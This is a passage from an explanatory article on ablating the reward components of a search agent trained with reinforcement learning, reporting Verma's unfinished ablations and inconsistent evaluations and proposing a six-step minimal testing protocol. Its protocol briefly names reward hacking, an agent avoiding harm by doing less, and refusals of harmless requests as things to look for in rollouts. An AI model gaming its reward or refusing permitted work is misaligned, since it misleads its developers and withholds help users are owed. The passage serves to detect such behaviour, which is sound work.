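|---|---|
| Keep only the overlap score | Excessive searching, then collapse |
| Remove the gate | Training continued, but results were worse |
| Replace the gate with a constant one | Worst of the completed tests, in Verma's judgement |
| Remove the bonus for using retrieved text | Ran out of memory at about step 618 |
| Remove the penalty for searches | Paused at about step 250 |
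| Remove the penalty for repeated searches | Not yet run |

Removing all four secondary components led to collapse (first row), so they matter as a group. None of the single-component tests finished, so the components' individual contributions remain unknown. Verma reports this openly but still suggests that the bonus for using retrieved text appears essential, although the evidence is weak because that run stopped with a memory error.

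The version without the gate did not collapse, although the original run, which also used an ungated sum, did. Verma had by then added other measures to stabilise training, which may explain the difference. If so, the missing gate is a better explanation for the agent's neglect of correct answers than for the collapse.

Even the final agent's accuracy is uncertain. The same model averaged 30.8% in one evaluation and 23.1% in another, each with 500 questions per dataset. Verma lists possible causes, including different tool descriptions, different rules for extracting answers and a change in the search system, but does not identify which was responsible. The agent ranked first among its variants in both evaluations, so a comparison within one evaluation can be sound even when the absolute scores are not. Comparing a new variant with a score from an earlier evaluation would be a mistake.

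### A minimal protocol

A full factorial with five runs per variant takes 80 training runs for four optional components, which few developers can afford for a large model. A smaller design can still answer the most important questions:

1. Train on the outcome reward alone, on the full reward, and on the full reward with each component removed in turn. With four optional components this makes six variants. Add a version that gives random rewards at the same rate as the component of most interest. If two components seem to depend on each other, train the remaining combinations of those two, with everything else fixed.

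2. Run the outcome-only and full versions three to five times each before starting on the others, and use the spread to estimate how many runs the rest need. If the answer is 44 and the budget allows five, look only for large effects. Report every run, including those that collapsed.

3. Choose the main measure and the stopping point in advance. Verma compared several ways of stabilising training and found that one led on validation accuracy at step 40, while another reached the highest training reward within 100 steps. A developer who picks the measure afterwards can make either one the winner.

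4. Test every variant on the same held-out tasks with the same prompts, tools and step limit. Measure task success, harm that the penalties don't name, refusals of harmless requests, and the number of actions per attempt. An agent that causes less harm because it does less will then be easy to recognise.

5. Log each component's raw score for every rollout, along with its effective weight in each group and the share of groups with no variation. These logs show whether a component ever influenced training. If a penalty applied to none of the rollouts, removing it can't have caused the difference between two agents.

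6. Read rollouts from every variant, ideally without knowing which variant produced them. Sixty random rollouts give a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a behaviour that occurs in 5% of them. Then read those with the highest rewards, where reward hacking is most likely to appear, and those that succeeded but scored poorly, where a penalty or format check may have misfired.
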